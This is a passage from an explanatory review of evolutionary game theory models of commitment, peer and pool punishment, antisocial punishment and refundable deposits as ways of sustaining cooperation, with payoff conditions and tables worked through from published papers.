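| Population taken over by a single proposer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Defectors | 2.3% |
| Commitment free-riders | 5.5% |
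| Fake committers | 24% |

A lone proposer in a population of fake committers collects compensation in every meeting, and one in a population of free-riders gets cooperation immediately. A lone proposer gains nothing only when the others are defectors, and proposing to them leaves it no worse off.

Moves in the opposite direction are much rarer. A single free-rider replaces a population of proposers about 0.3 per cent of the time, and a single defector about 0.03 per cent. The population therefore tends to pass through cooperators on its way from proposers to defectors. In the long run, it spends about 68 per cent of its time as proposers, 14 per cent as defectors, 11 per cent as free-riders, 5 per cent as cooperators and 3 per cent as fake committers.

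Commitment is more vulnerable than peer punishment to people who leave enforcement to others. When everyone cooperates, cooperators who don't punish can replace punishers only by chance, but proposers still give up some payoff to arrange agreements, which gives cooperators who don't propose a small but constant advantage. Commitment makes up for this because it helps a population recover from defection more easily than peer punishment does.

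These figures are based on the assumption that mutation is rare, so they leave out lasting mixtures of strategies. But proposers and free-riders each do better when they are the rarer type, and Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues find that the two can coexist in a stable mixture.

### Commitment compared with punishment

Han and colleagues also replaced the proposers in their model with peer punishers and kept the other four strategies. When enforcement cost about 0.05, punishers needed a fine of about 14 to produce as much cooperation as proposers achieved with much lower compensation.

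The figures below come from the two versions of the model, again with b = 2, c = 1, a population of 100 and β = 0.1. Each row uses the same cost for a and k and the same amount for d and f.

| Cost (a or k) | Compensation or fine (d or f) | Share of time as proposers | Share of time as punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 81% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 83% | 79% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 28% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 29% | 52% |

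At this cost, a fine of 2.05 is enough for punishers to pass the risk-dominance test, but they need the larger fine of 14 to get established. With a fine of 4, punishers in a very large population do better than defectors only once they make up 26 per cent of it. A fine of 14 lowers that threshold to about 7.5 per cent. Proposers have no such threshold because they don't play with anyone who refuses.

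Punishment can do better than commitment when the arrangement cost is high. A cost of 0.75 is above the limit of 0.67, so free-riders risk-dominate proposers and become the most common type. Punishers avoid this by fining free-riders, who defect when nobody offers them an agreement.

Even when the cost is high, punishers do better than proposers only if the fine is also large, and their advantage then grows with the fine. At a cost of 0.75 and a fine of 4, punishers still do worse.

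The comparison leaves out antisocial punishment, and including it would probably favour commitment further. Han and colleagues conclude that commitments don't lead to antisocial punishment. This follows from how they define compensation, since players who cooperate never owe it.

### Sharing the cost of the agreement

Free-riders profit by letting others pay, so Han and colleagues added a proposer who asks the partner to pay half of the cost a. A partner who refuses doesn't get to play, even if they would have kept the agreement.

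A free-rider now has two choices, and neither gives an advantage over the proposer. Refusing to share means earning nothing, as the defector does. Agreeing to share means earning b − c − a/2, exactly what the proposer earns from the same meeting. The test against a free-rider who shares becomes

(b − c − a/2) + (b − c − a/2) > (b − c − a/2) + 0,

and simplifies to

a < 2(b − c).

With b = 2 and c = 1, the limit rises from 0.67 to 2. An agreement that costs 2 takes 1 from each player, which equals each player's gain from cooperating. Cost sharing therefore keeps proposers ahead of free-riders as long as the agreement costs less than the two players together gain by cooperating.

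The compensation needed to deter fake committers also falls, from c + 3a/4 to c + a/4, because a fake committer who accepts has already paid half the cost. At a = 0.25 the new threshold is 1.06. Sharing also helps against plain cooperators, because a cooperator who shares the cost earns the same 0.875 as the proposers around them, which removes most of the advantage that started the cycle.

Han and colleagues describe this change as trading generosity for stability. They are comparing it with pool punishment, which Sigmund and colleagues had described as trading efficiency for stability because people keep paying into the fund when nobody defects. Cost sharing wastes no additional money, because two proposers pay a total of *a* under either rule.

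A proposer who asks partners to share the cost of an agreement loses some who would cooperate but won't contribute, even if the payment is tiny. A proposer who pays the whole cost therefore does slightly better when agreements are almost free. Han and colleagues suggest that paying the whole cost might also do better if it earned the proposer a good reputation, but they don't include reputation in the model.

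### Who makes the defaulter pay?

Every result so far assumes that fake committers pay the d they owe. In *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, Han writes that the 2013 model and several of its successors assume an institution enforces this payment. Proposers pay nothing beyond a for enforcement, and the institution never orders the wrong player to pay.

*Words are not Wind* (2023) accepts that compensation can solve the prisoner's dilemma but objects that this requires someone who can enforce it. That is a substantial assumption. Peer punishment worked worst in cities with weak rule of law, and enforceable contracts are not an obvious replacement for it there.

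Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, however. If proposers receive compensation only with probability p, their average compensation is pd, and the condition against fake committers becomes

pd > c + 3a/4.

With a = 0.25 and d = 4, proposers can still prevail if they collect a little over 30 per cent of the time, but with d = 2 they must collect about 60 per cent of the time. A larger penalty can therefore compensate for unreliable collection, at least in the model, which assumes that every defaulter can afford to pay. If p is zero, the condition fails whatever the cost, so promises alone don't protect the proposer.

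Han and colleagues' 2012 paper mentions that commitments can be enforced through legal contracts, deposits (such as those for rented accommodation), damage to reputation or emotional suffering. Their model represents all of these with a single number, d, which the defaulter loses and the other player gains.

That works for a deposit that goes to the injured party, but guilt and a bad reputation hurt the defaulter without paying anyone. If the proposer receives nothing, the risk-dominance condition becomes

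d > 2c + 3a/2,

exactly twice the original threshold. At a = 0.25, a bad conscience would have to cost the fake committer 2.38 to protect proposers as well as compensation of 1.19 does.

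## Does adding peer punishment to commitments work better than either alone?

Commitment and peer punishment have different weaknesses. Proposers can become established among defectors, but commitment free-riders displace them when agreements are expensive. Punishers can fine those free-riders but rarely become established themselves. In 2016, Han and Lenaerts proposed that a player who used both methods could overcome both problems. In the same year, Han alone asked whether commitments could protect punishers from defectors who punish cooperators. In both models, combining the two methods produces more cooperation than using either alone, but for different reasons.

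### A player who switches between the two methods

Han and Lenaerts add a combined player who chooses a method before each meeting, acting as a commitment proposer with probability q and as a peer punisher otherwise. The choice can't depend on who the partner is, because the two have never met.

Two combined players always cooperate with each other, and they pay for an agreement whenever at least one of them proposes it, which happens in three-quarters of their meetings at q = 0.5. Each earns b − c − aq + aq²/2 on average.

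Putting the payoffs into the risk-dominance test gives one condition for each type of free-rider. The combined player prevails over defectors when

f(1 − q) + q(b + c + k − a) + aq²/2 > 2c + k,

over fake committers when

f(1 − q) + 2qd + q(k − 2a) + aq²/2 > 2c + k,

and over commitment free-riders when

f(1 − q) + q(b + c + k − 2a) + aq²/2 > 2c + k.

The fine f matters less as q rises, because a player who proposes more often punishes less often. Compensation d appears only in the condition for fake committers, the only type that pays it. The condition for commitment free-riders is the same as the one for defectors, except that qa is also subtracted from the left side, because a free-rider accepts the proposal and leaves the proposer to pay for it. Any combined player who meets the condition for commitment free-riders therefore also meets the one for defectors.

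The next table shows the margin in each test (the left side minus the right side) for b = 2, c = 1, a = k = 0.75 and d = f = 5.

| Probability of proposing (q) | Margin against defectors | Against fake committers | Against commitment free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 4.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 6.88 | −0.13 |

At q = 0 the three types are indistinguishable, because nobody offers them an agreement and they all defect. Proposing more often helps a lot against fake committers but hurts against the other two. A player who always proposes fails against commitment free-riders by 0.125, and raising d doesn't change that. With these numbers, a little punishment fixes the failure, and the margin stays positive as long as q is below about 0.94. Han and Lenaerts prove more generally that if the player punishes at all, a large enough fine passes all three tests,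 whatever the other costs are.

### How much more often does the combined player prevail?

Han and Lenaerts computed how much of the time a population of 100 spends in each state, with imitation strength β = 0.1, b = 2 and c = 1. They set the two costs equal and the two penalties equal so that neither method had a built-in advantage. Across the costs and penalties they tried, combined players were more common over a wide range of q than either pure punishers or pure proposers would have been. The range was wider when the costs were low. Its upper end was close to 1 when penalties were small, and both ends moved down as penalties rose.

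The shares below are a calculation from the published formulas, with both costs at 0.75.

| Probability of proposing (q) | Share of time as combined players, d = f = 5 | d = f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (punishers) | 18% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 51% |
| 0.75 | 37% | 49% |
| 1 (proposers) | 28% | 29% |

The best of these five players proposes three times out of four when penalties are 5, but only one time in four when they are 10, and the improvement over pure punishment is then small. Han and Lenaerts likewise report that the best q falls as the penalty rises. A heavier fine keeps making punishment more effective, whereas heavier compensation stops helping once it has driven out the fake committers. Han and Lenaerts also find that proposing more often is worthwhile when cooperation is more valuable. One reason is that a larger b raises the limit on what an agreement may cost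 but does not reduce the fine a punisher needs.

The largest improvements in the paper exceed 100 per cent and occur when costs are high and the penalty has passed a threshold, conditions under which both pure methods do badly. For example, with both costs at 1.5 and both penalties at 7, the formulas predict that the population spends about 9 per cent of its time as pure punishers or as pure proposers, and about 19 per cent as players who divide evenly between the two methods. The percentage gain alone could easily mislead readers, because the population still defects most of the time even after this doubling.

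Han and Lenaerts also put players with many different values of q into the same population, including pure punishers and pure proposers. Over a wide range of costs and penalties, the most common type of player had an intermediate q. So the advantage of an intermediate q doesn't depend on testing one value at a time.

### Is it a synergy?

By the risk-dominance test, the two methods together can't do anything that neither can do alone, although the word "synergy" suggests they can. Each of the three margins is a straight line in q plus aq²/2, so its graph bends upwards and never rises above the straight line joining its two ends. If a margin is positive for some q between 0 and 1, it must therefore be positive at q = 0 or at q = 1.

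Suppose a combined player passes all three tests. The three margins are equal at q = 0. If that shared value is positive, a pure punisher also passes all three. If it isn't, each margin must be positive at q = 1, so a pure proposer passes all three. A combined player can therefore beat every type of free-rider only where one of the pure players already could. This follows from the published conditions, though Han and Lenaerts don't state it, and it holds even when a differs from k and d differs from f.

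In the example with costs of 0.75 and penalties of 5, pure punishers, unlike proposers, pass the test against each type, by 2.25. Yet punishers hold the population only 18 per cent of the time, less than proposers do. The test compares how likely takeover is in each direction but does not account for how rare both may be.

The difference comes from how the first player to try each strategy fares among defectors. A lone proposer earns 0 per meeting, the same as everybody else. A lone punisher earns −c − k, which is −1.75 here, while the defectors earn nearly 0. A combined player who proposes half the time loses half as much, 0.875. The next table gives the resulting chances of takeover, again calculated from the published formulas.

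| | Punisher (q = 0) | Combined (q = 0.5) | Proposer (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over a population of defectors | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Takes over commitment free-riders | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Takes over fake committers | 0.2% | 9.6% | 28% |
| Loses to a single commitment free-rider | almost never | 0.006% | 2.2% |
| Loses to a single plain cooperator | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% |

Punishers are hard to displace but seldom become established. Proposers become established easily, but commitment free-riders then replace them more often than they replace the free-riders. The combined player is about three times as likely as a punisher to take over from defectors, and almost as safe as a punisher from commitment free-riders. Its drawback, shown in the bottom row, is that plain cooperators displace it three times as readily as they displace punishers, because they avoid the cost of agreements.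 Defectors then take over from the cooperators.

This is an advantage, and it may matter more than the inequality in a population that keeps changing. But it is a compromise between two known strengths. The model does not show the combination working when the fines and agreements are each inadequate on their own.

### Two reasons for caution about the gain

The comparison measures success by how often the combined strategy prevails, not by average payoff. When everyone cooperates, punishers earn the full b − c, but combined players earn less because their agreements keep reducing their payoffs. With penalties of 10, the combined player with q = 0.25 prevails 56 per cent of the time and the pure punisher 52 per cent, but the long-run average payoff per meeting is about 0.50 with the combined player and 0.54 with the pure punisher. With penalties of 5, the combined player does better on both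 measures.

Those averages assume rare mutation, so they leave out the fines that players pay while one strategy is replacing another. Han, Duong and Perc (2024) included these fines in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*. In a population of 50 with a mutation rate of 1 per cent, peer punishment usually produced more cooperation than peer reward, in which players pay to raise a cooperator's payoff. But reward usually gave the population a higher total payoff, and total payoff under punishment tended to fall as the fine grew relative to the punisher's cost. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) also reports that more cooperation does not always bring higher welfare. Since the combined player does best with large fines, its success could come with a lower total payoff than the shares in the table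 suggest.

The assumption of rare mutation also leaves out a stable mixture of commitment free-riders and the pure proposers used for comparison, which may make pure commitment look worse than it is. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues derived this mixture, and at a = 0.75 their formula gives 40 per cent proposers. If players meet at random, 64 per cent of meetings then include a proposer and end in cooperation. None of the other three types could enter such a population when rare.

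How much worse depends on the size of the population. With 100 players and weak imitation, the payoff differences that maintain the mixture are so small that chance soon breaks it up. In a larger population, the mixture would last. At penalties of 5, combined players can form such a mixture only if q is above roughly 0.9. Otherwise, either they or the free-riders take over completely.

### When defectors can punish too

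Everything so far assumes that only cooperators punish, but Han lets defectors punish too. He calls cooperators who fine defectors "social punishers" and defectors who fine cooperators "antisocial punishers." Both pay k to impose a fine of f.

When the two meet, they fine each other. The social punisher earns −c − k − f and the antisocial punisher earns b − k − f. The risk-dominance test favours the antisocial punisher when

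0 + (b − k − f) > (b − c) + (−c − k − f),

and this simplifies to 2c > 0. The fines have cancelled out, leaving the same inequality by which plain defection beats plain cooperation. Against an opponent who can hit back equally hard, a social punisher gains nothing in this test from a heavier fine.

Commitments protect cooperators from antisocial punishers, who defect and punish those who cooperate. An antisocial punisher will refuse a proposal to commit, and the proposer then declines to play, so no one has cooperated and there is no one to punish. Han and colleagues had already argued that commitments don't lead to antisocial punishment, but they hadn't put commitments and antisocial punishers in the same population.

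Han's full model has seven strategies: proposers, plain cooperators, plain defectors, social punishers, antisocial punishers, plus fake committers and commitment free-riders that fine cooperators when no agreement is in force. He compared it with a punishment-only model and a commitment-only model, using 10,000 random sets of parameters so that the results wouldn't depend on a single example. Every set used a donation game with c = 1 and b between 2 and 6. Each cost was between 0 and 3, and each penalty was between one and ten times its cost.

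| | Punishment only | Commitment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation | 8% | 41% | 65% |
| Share of parameter sets with cooperation above 50% | 0% | 45% | 75% |

The averages depend on the ranges he sampled, and a penalty of ten times its cost is generous. But the ordering is clear, and the difference between the first and third columns is hard to explain by the choice of numbers. Punishment alone did not reach 50 per cent cooperation in any of the 10,000 sets.

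### Why punishers prevail and proposers don't

In Han's main example of the full model, the population consists of social punishers 66 per cent of the time and proposers only 12 per cent, even though proposers are the ones antisocial punishers can't punish. Plain cooperators add another 3 per cent, for a total of 81 per cent cooperation.

The payoffs printed for this example are T = 4, R = 3, P = 0 and S = 1. They do not form a prisoner's dilemma, because S is larger than P, which makes cooperation the best reply to a defector. The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign, since S = −1 gives the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1. Recalculating the seven-strategy model with S = −1 gives about 64 per cent punishers and about 80 per cent total cooperation, close to the printed figures. The random sample is still better evidence for the general claim, and the example is mainly useful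 for showing how the population changes.

When S = −1, both costs are 1 and both penalties are 3, a lone social punisher in a population of antisocial punishers earns −5 per meeting and practically never takes over. A lone proposer in the same population earns 0, like everyone else, and takes over about 3.9 per cent of the time, so the population escapes defection through proposers.

Proposers don't hold the population for long, though. Two proposers earn 2.5 each, because they must still pay for an agreement. A social punisher among them accepts every proposal, pays for none and earns 3. Social punishers risk-dominate proposers whenever a is above zero, and here a single punisher replaces the proposers 5.6 per cent of the time. A plain cooperator does so just as often, but defectors of every kind can then easily invade.

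Once social punishers have taken over, a newcomer who defects does badly. An antisocial punisher, for example, pays to fine cooperators and is fined by all of them, so it earns 0 per meeting while they earn 3. It takes over about once in 6,000 attempts. Antisocial punishers still risk-dominate social punishers, because social punishers replace them even less often, but neither takeover is frequent enough to matter much. Social punishers still usually lose their hold through slow drift to plain cooperators, whom defectors then replace.

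When players can't propose agreements, cooperation declines in the same way but can't recover. In Han's example, social punishers then dominate the population only 1 per cent of the time, and defectors and antisocial punishers account for nearly all the rest. He describes commitment as a catalyst for punishment, which is apt because few players are making agreements at any given moment, yet social punishers would hardly appear without them.

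*The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* notes that rare loners help peer punishers in a similar way in the public goods game. They don't in Rand and Nowak's model, where loners can punish cooperators. Han's population also ends up better off than one that relies on commitment alone, because most of the time its players cooperate without paying for agreements.

### Would the combined player survive antisocial punishment?

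Han and Lenaerts leave antisocial punishment out of their model, and Han leaves out the combined player. Each paper lists its missing case as future work. But the two sets of payoffs are compatible, so we can work out what would happen in the risk-dominance test.

Against an antisocial punisher who refuses agreements, the combined player's condition becomes

q(b + c − a) + aq²/2 > 2c.

Against a commitment free-rider who fines cooperators when there is no agreement, it becomes

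q(b + c − 2a) + aq²/2 > 2c.

Neither k nor f appears in these conditions, because the two players impose the same fine on each other at the same cost. The punishing part of the strategy therefore doesn't change either margin.

In the example with a = 0.75, b = 2 and c = 1, a player who proposes half the time has a margin of 0.97 against ordinary commitment free-riders but −1.16 against free-riders who punish cooperators. Proposing more often raises the second margin, but only to −0.125 when the player always proposes (q = 1), the same as for pure commitment. To beat the antisocial punisher who refuses agreements, the combined player must propose at least 79 per cent of the time.

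So the combined player loses its main attraction, which is that it can deal with commitment free-riders when agreements are expensive, if the free-riders can punish too. The margin starts at −2c and bends upwards, and it can become positive only if a pure proposer would also pass. Han and Lenaerts' version may be a fair approximation for cities such as Boston or Copenhagen, where Herrmann and colleagues saw less antisocial punishment, but it is a poor one for Athens or Muscat.

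Han's arrangement is less exposed to this problem because no player has to do both jobs. Proposers displace the antisocial punishers without ever punishing, and social punishers arrive afterwards, when few antisocial punishers are left to fine them. Agreements must still cost little enough for proposers to displace commitment free-riders. Within the ranges he sampled, about two-thirds of the parameter sets meet that condition.

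### What the results depend on

Both models concern pairs, and the proposer's main defence is to refuse to play with a defector. In a pair, the proposer loses only that one partner, but in a public goods group, refusing also means giving up the game with everyone else. Han and Lenaerts expect their model to extend to groups, but the argument about lone newcomers would need to be reworked for that case.

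The modellers also chose which strategies to include, and their lists are short. In the seven-strategy model, nobody both proposes agreements and punishes, and proposers can't fine people who refuse to commit. Han omits some strategies because others on the list always do better. That is a sound reason, but a strategy that no one thought of can still change the result, as antisocial punishment changed the results of the earlier models. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, object that most punishment models restrict behaviour in this way. When they allowed every possible strategy in a public goods game with punishment, coordinated punishment could emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic players limited how long it lasted.

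Han assumes that nobody retaliates once a fake committer has paid compensation, and this assumption protects proposers more directly than any other. Han acknowledges in a footnote that the payment itself might start a fight, but sets that possibility aside. Herrmann and colleagues' data show signs of revenge, which gives some reason to worry about it.

Suppose that fake committers could pay k to fine the proposer f after handing over the compensation. The condition for proposers to prevail over them would change from d > c + 3a/4 to

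d > c + 3a/4 + (f − k)/2.

In Han's main example, the compensation needed would rise from 1.75 to 2.75. Han assumes compensation of 3, which would still be enough, but a lone proposer among fake committers would lose 2 per meeting instead of gaining 1. Higher compensation could offset this loss, since the two sides agree on the amount in advance.

Retaliation for declining to play would do more damage. If antisocial punishers could fine a proposer who declined to play with them, a lone proposer in the same example would earn −3 per meeting, while the punisher would lose 1. The proposer would then face a milder form of the difficulty that a lone social punisher faces. A compensation clause would not help, because the two players never reached an agreement.

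## Can those who refuse to commit be punished for refusing?

In the models so far, a player who refuses to commit loses only the chance to play with a proposer. That loss is enough to deter refusal when people meet in pairs, but a fishing crew that refuses to sign a quota agreement can keep fishing the same waters and benefit from the others' restraint. The committed players then need another way to deter refusal. They can call off the agreement when anyone refuses, or fine the refusers. Theorists have modelled both using deposits that players pay in advance and get back if they keep the rules.

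### Calling off the agreement

In *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, Gerber and Wichardt (2009) ask every member of a group to pay a deposit before a public goods game. If everyone pays, members who contribute an agreed share get their deposits back. If anyone refuses, all deposits are refunded and the group plays the ordinary game.

In the earlier five-player game, with a multiplier of 3 and a contribution of 1, a player gains 0.4 by free-riding, so any deposit above 0.4 makes contributing worthwhile once everyone has paid. Refusing to pay the deposit doesn't help either, because everyone then defects and finishes with nothing, whereas if everyone contributed, each would finish with 2. Nobody has to fine the refuser, but one stubborn or careless person can end cooperation for the whole group. If 90 per cent of people were willing to pay, only 59 per cent of randomly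 drawn groups of five would reach an agreement.

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli et al., 2026) applies the idea to repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round. Self-interested players normally can't sustain cooperation in these games. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so everyone defects there, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. In the deposit scheme, players can pay a neutral intermediary a small amount after each round. At the end, the intermediary refunds everyone except the first player who defected or skipped a payment, so players have something to lose even in the last round. Skipping a payment also ends cooperation for the rest of the game, which makes it worthwhile to keep paying.

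Paying a deposit in instalments costs less than paying it all at the start, because people value money now more than the same money later. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth 95 per cent of the same payoff today. Deposits of 0.1 a round then add up to 10 after 100 rounds, but they cost at most 2 in today's terms, however long the game lasts. Paying 10 at the start would cost almost the full 10.

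Ending all cooperation after a defection also hurts players who kept the rules. But if some of the others go on contributing, the defector continues to benefit from their contributions. Salizzoni and colleagues calculate that deterring defection then takes a larger deposit, in a public goods game with eight players and ten rounds.

### Fining the people who refuse

Sasaki, Okada and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment to Cooperation and Peer Punishment*, let the agreement continue when some people refuse to join it. Their model has three stages:

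1. Each player pays a refundable deposit to a neutral institution, pays a non-refundable fee into a punishment fund, or pays nothing.
2. Each player plays one donation game with a random partner.
3. Each player meets another person at random, knows what that person did in the first two stages, and decides whether to fine them.

Players who pay the deposit promise to cooperate, to fine defectors and to fine non-committers. They get the deposit back only if they do all of this. The model's six strategies are:

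| Strategy | Before the game | In the game | Fines | Who fines this player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Pays nothing | Defects | Nobody | Peer punishers, pool punishers, faithful committers |
| Plain cooperator | Pays nothing | Cooperates | Nobody | Pool punishers, faithful committers |
| Peer punisher | Pays nothing | Cooperates | Defectors | Pool punishers, faithful committers |
| Pool punisher | Pays into the fund | Cooperates | Defectors and non-committers, through the fund | Nobody |
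| Faithful committer | Pays the deposit | Cooperates | Defectors and non-committers, in person | Nobody |
| Fake committer | Pays the deposit and loses it | Defects | Nobody | Peer punishers, pool punishers, faithful committers |

Fining a defector costs the punisher k₁ and takes f₁ from the defector, while fining a non-committer costs k₀ and takes f₀. A defector who also refused to commit pays both fines, and the punisher pays both costs. In the published example, b = 3, c = 1, and each fine is 3 and costs the punisher 1.

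### Why any positive fine keeps out a lone cooperator

Plain cooperators can replace peer punishers by drift because the two earn the same when nobody defects. Faithful committers can recognize plain cooperators because plain cooperators haven't paid the deposit.

Suppose one plain cooperator appears in a population of faithful committers. The committers get their deposits back and hardly ever meet anyone they have to fine, so they earn b − c. The newcomer earns b − c − f₀, which is less whenever

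f₀ > 0.

In a population of pool punishers, everyone has already paid k₀ + k₁ into the fund, so they earn b − c − k₀ − k₁ even when nobody needs fining. The plain cooperator now does worse only if

f₀ > k₀ + k₁.

In the published example, pool punishment needs a fine on non-committers above 2 to be stable, and deposits need only a fine above zero.

A tiny fine protects committers against a single newcomer who refuses to commit, but not against a larger group. When faithful committers make up a share x of the population and plain cooperators the rest, the committers earn more only if f₀x > k₀(1 − x), where f₀ is the fine and k₀ is the cost. With a cost of 1 and a fine of 3, committers must exceed 25 per cent of the population. With a fine of 0.1, they must exceed 91 per cent, so they would earn less than the plain cooperators if one player in ten refused to commit.

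The same calculation gives the share that each kind of punisher needs in the published example:

| Share needed to do better than | Pool punishers | Faithful committers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperators | 67% | 25% |
| Defectors | 50% | 37.5% |

Ordinary peer punishers need 50 per cent to do better than defectors, compared with 37.5 per cent under the deposit scheme. The second fine accounts for this difference, since a peer punisher who could fine defectors 6 at a cost of 2 would also need 37.5 per cent, without any commitment. The deposit scheme's real advantage over peer punishment is against plain cooperators.

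### Where the population ends up

Sasaki and colleagues used the replicator equation to model a very large population of plain cooperators, defectors, pool punishers and faithful committers. The population ended in either full commitment or universal defection. In the published example, about 65 per cent of starting mixtures led to full commitment. Full commitment is stable against plain cooperators and defectors if f₁ exceeds c and f₀ exceeds zero.

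In this competition, faithful committers would displace pool punishers at any positive fee, because they pay for punishment only when they meet someone to punish. Refunding unused fees wouldn't change this, as long as some of the money still went on running costs such as police wages. Pool punishment does especially badly in the example because the fees of 2 use up the entire gain from cooperation, leaving pool punishers no better off than a population of defectors.

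The 65 per cent is a share of possible starting mixtures, many of which already contain many punishers, not the chance that commitment spreads from a single player. A lone faithful committer among defectors earns −3, because they get nothing in return for cooperating and then pay both punishment costs. A lone peer punisher would earn −2, and a lone proposer in Han and colleagues' 2013 model earns 0 by declining to play. Promising to punish refusers therefore makes it harder for commitment to get started.

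Sasaki and colleagues expect faithful commitment to emerge where pool punishment already exists. Their account doesn't explain how pool punishment began, so they point to earlier work on rewards, signalling and optional participation.

### How large must the deposit be?

A lone fake committer in a population of faithful committers saves c by defecting but loses the deposit and pays f₁. The fake committer does worse if

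deposit > c − f₁.

With c = 1 and f₁ = 3, the right-hand side is −2, so the fine alone is enough and the deposit adds nothing.

While pool punishers are still common, fake committers also have the advantage of not paying into the fund. Sasaki and colleagues give a sufficient condition for keeping fake committers out of any mixture of pool punishers and faithful committers:

deposit > k₀ + k₁ + c.

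This requires a deposit above 3 in the example. The condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores the fine that fake committers pay for defecting. Counting that fine lowers the requirement to zero.

Players could also pay the deposit and then punish cooperators. The institution can treat this as breaking the rules and keep their deposits. If each act of antisocial punishment costs the punisher g, the sufficient condition becomes

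deposit > k₀ + k₁ + c − g.

The required deposit is smaller because these players also spend money on punishing. Antisocial punishers who refuse to commit have no deposit to lose, so the fines on non-committers and defectors must be large enough to keep them out, as the published fines are.

These conditions apply only when antisocial punishers are rare enough that their fines barely affect the average committer. Suppose instead that every defector in the example refuses to commit and also fines cooperators 3 at a cost of 1. Faithful committers then earn more than these defectors only once they exceed 50 per cent of the population, up from 37.5 per cent. Full commitment remains stable, but it is harder to reach where people often punish cooperators.

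### Committers who would never punish

Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge a more serious weakness, which is that a player could pay the deposit and cooperate without intending to punish anyone. While everybody commits and cooperates, this player gets the deposit back and earns b − c, the same as a faithful committer. These non-punishing committers can therefore spread by chance, as plain cooperators do among peer punishers.

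With the published values, a lone defector who refuses to commit saves 1 by not cooperating and pays up to 6 in fines, so defection becomes profitable once fewer than one player in six would actually punish. A deposit above 1 still deters fake committers at that point, because the institution keeps it even if no player imposes a fine. Players who refuse to pay the deposit escape this penalty. If everyone had to pay it, the agreement would not need a promise to punish.

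As a remedy, they propose that committers prove they are willing to punish. They argue that faking this would be costly if an inspection could come at any time. Their model doesn't include inspections, so it's unclear what would count as proof or who would pay for the checks. Regular inspections could bring back the permanent running costs that made pool punishment wasteful.

A visible willingness to punish might also make up for its cost by changing how others behave. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* considers whether being committed to punish could be an advantage even when punishing is costly. In the paper's model, faithful committers have no such advantage because defectors never change their behaviour in response to a threat. In *Sanctions as honest signals*, by contrast, players learn whether anyone has paid for a punishment fund before they decide whether to contribute,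 so the threat can influence their decision, although the fund's supporters still have to pay in advance.

Occasional mistakes may offer a cheaper solution. If some people forget to pay the deposit, committers regularly meet someone they are supposed to fine. Faithful committers pay k₀ to impose the fine, while those who won't punish lose their deposits if the institution notices. Faithful committers therefore do better if the deposit exceeds k₀ and the institution detects those who fail to punish.

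Han found a similar effect in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*. Without mistakes, committers who would cooperate even without an agreement earned the same as committers who would defect without one. When players sometimes made errors in deciding whether to join, the committers who would defect without an agreement did better, and cooperation rose slightly. Neither type punishes anyone, so this result supports the general idea but doesn't test it for faithful committers.

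### What the institution has to know and what it costs

Sasaki and colleagues assume that everyone knows what everyone else did, perhaps through reputation. This is a strong assumption because players usually did not play with the person they may punish. The institution can check fairly easily who paid a deposit, but before it can refund anyone, it must also find out who failed to punish a stranger, which is much harder.

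Salizzoni and colleagues write that their intermediary must observe every action and payment, hold the money, and honour the refund rule. In theory, it can easily stay solvent, since it never owes players more than they paid in. They write that their scheme "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it". The same is true of faithful commitment, where players need to trust the institution instead of one another.

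The model also assumes that holding deposits is free. If having money tied up costs each committer z, a plain cooperator who refuses to commit saves z, so the fine must satisfy f₀ > z instead of f₀ > 0. For a deposit of 3 and a holding cost of 5 per cent, the fine has to exceed 0.15. Deposits are still cheaper than pool punishment in this case, but a poor player might not have 3 to deposit and, under the model, would be fined for refusing.

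### Fining people who cooperate

Faithful committers fine plain cooperators and peer punishers, who have contributed as much as anyone. The model depends on these fines because if cooperators could avoid the deposit without being fined, they would earn the same as faithful committers and could replace them by drift. Sasaki and colleagues write that the "true public enemies are those who are not willing to commit". These fines are antisocial punishment by Herrmann and colleagues' definition. People who cooperate without a contract might well object to them, and the fines could provoke revenge, which the model leaves out.

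Non-committers can also be important to cooperation. In *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives (2024)*, an agreement takes effect only if enough members of a group commit, and nobody is punished if it doesn't. When the required number was low, only non-committers survived, and cooperation came from those of them who cooperated conditionally. A fine on all non-committers would have punished these cooperators.

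### Do later models confirm the result?

The later models closest to this one don't test its central assumption, because they don't fine people merely for refusing to commit. In Han's institutional model, players who refuse to commit are not punished. García and Traulsen let players support an institution that punishes defectors, one that punishes cooperators, both or neither. Supporters pay for an institution only if enough players back it. Its fines depend on whether a person contributed to the public good, so people aren't fined for refusing to support it.

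Song and colleagues penalise refusal, but in their model refusing means leaving the game. The penalty nearly eliminated peer punishers, who rely on people leaving when defection is common. In the model of Sasaki and colleagues, non-committers stay in the game and keep benefiting from others' cooperation, so fining them doesn't discourage anyone from leaving. The two results are compatible, but they suggest that a penalty for refusing an agreement could backfire if it also fell on people who didn't want to play.

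## When does excluding non-committers work better than refusing to act or punishing?

Instead of fining people who refuse to join them, committed members of a group can abandon the project, go ahead and let the refusers benefit, or pay to keep them from benefiting. For example, countries that sign an environmental treaty sometimes restrict trade with countries that don't, although outsiders may find ways around the restriction.

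*Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2014) compares abandoning the project with restricting access to it. Proposers ask everyone in the group to contribute and split the arrangement cost *a* among themselves. If anyone refuses, AVOID players call the game off and everybody earns nothing. RESTRICT players go ahead and split a further cost *w* to limit each non-committer to a fraction *s* of a committed member's share, where *s* = 0 is complete exclusion and *s* = 1 is no restriction.

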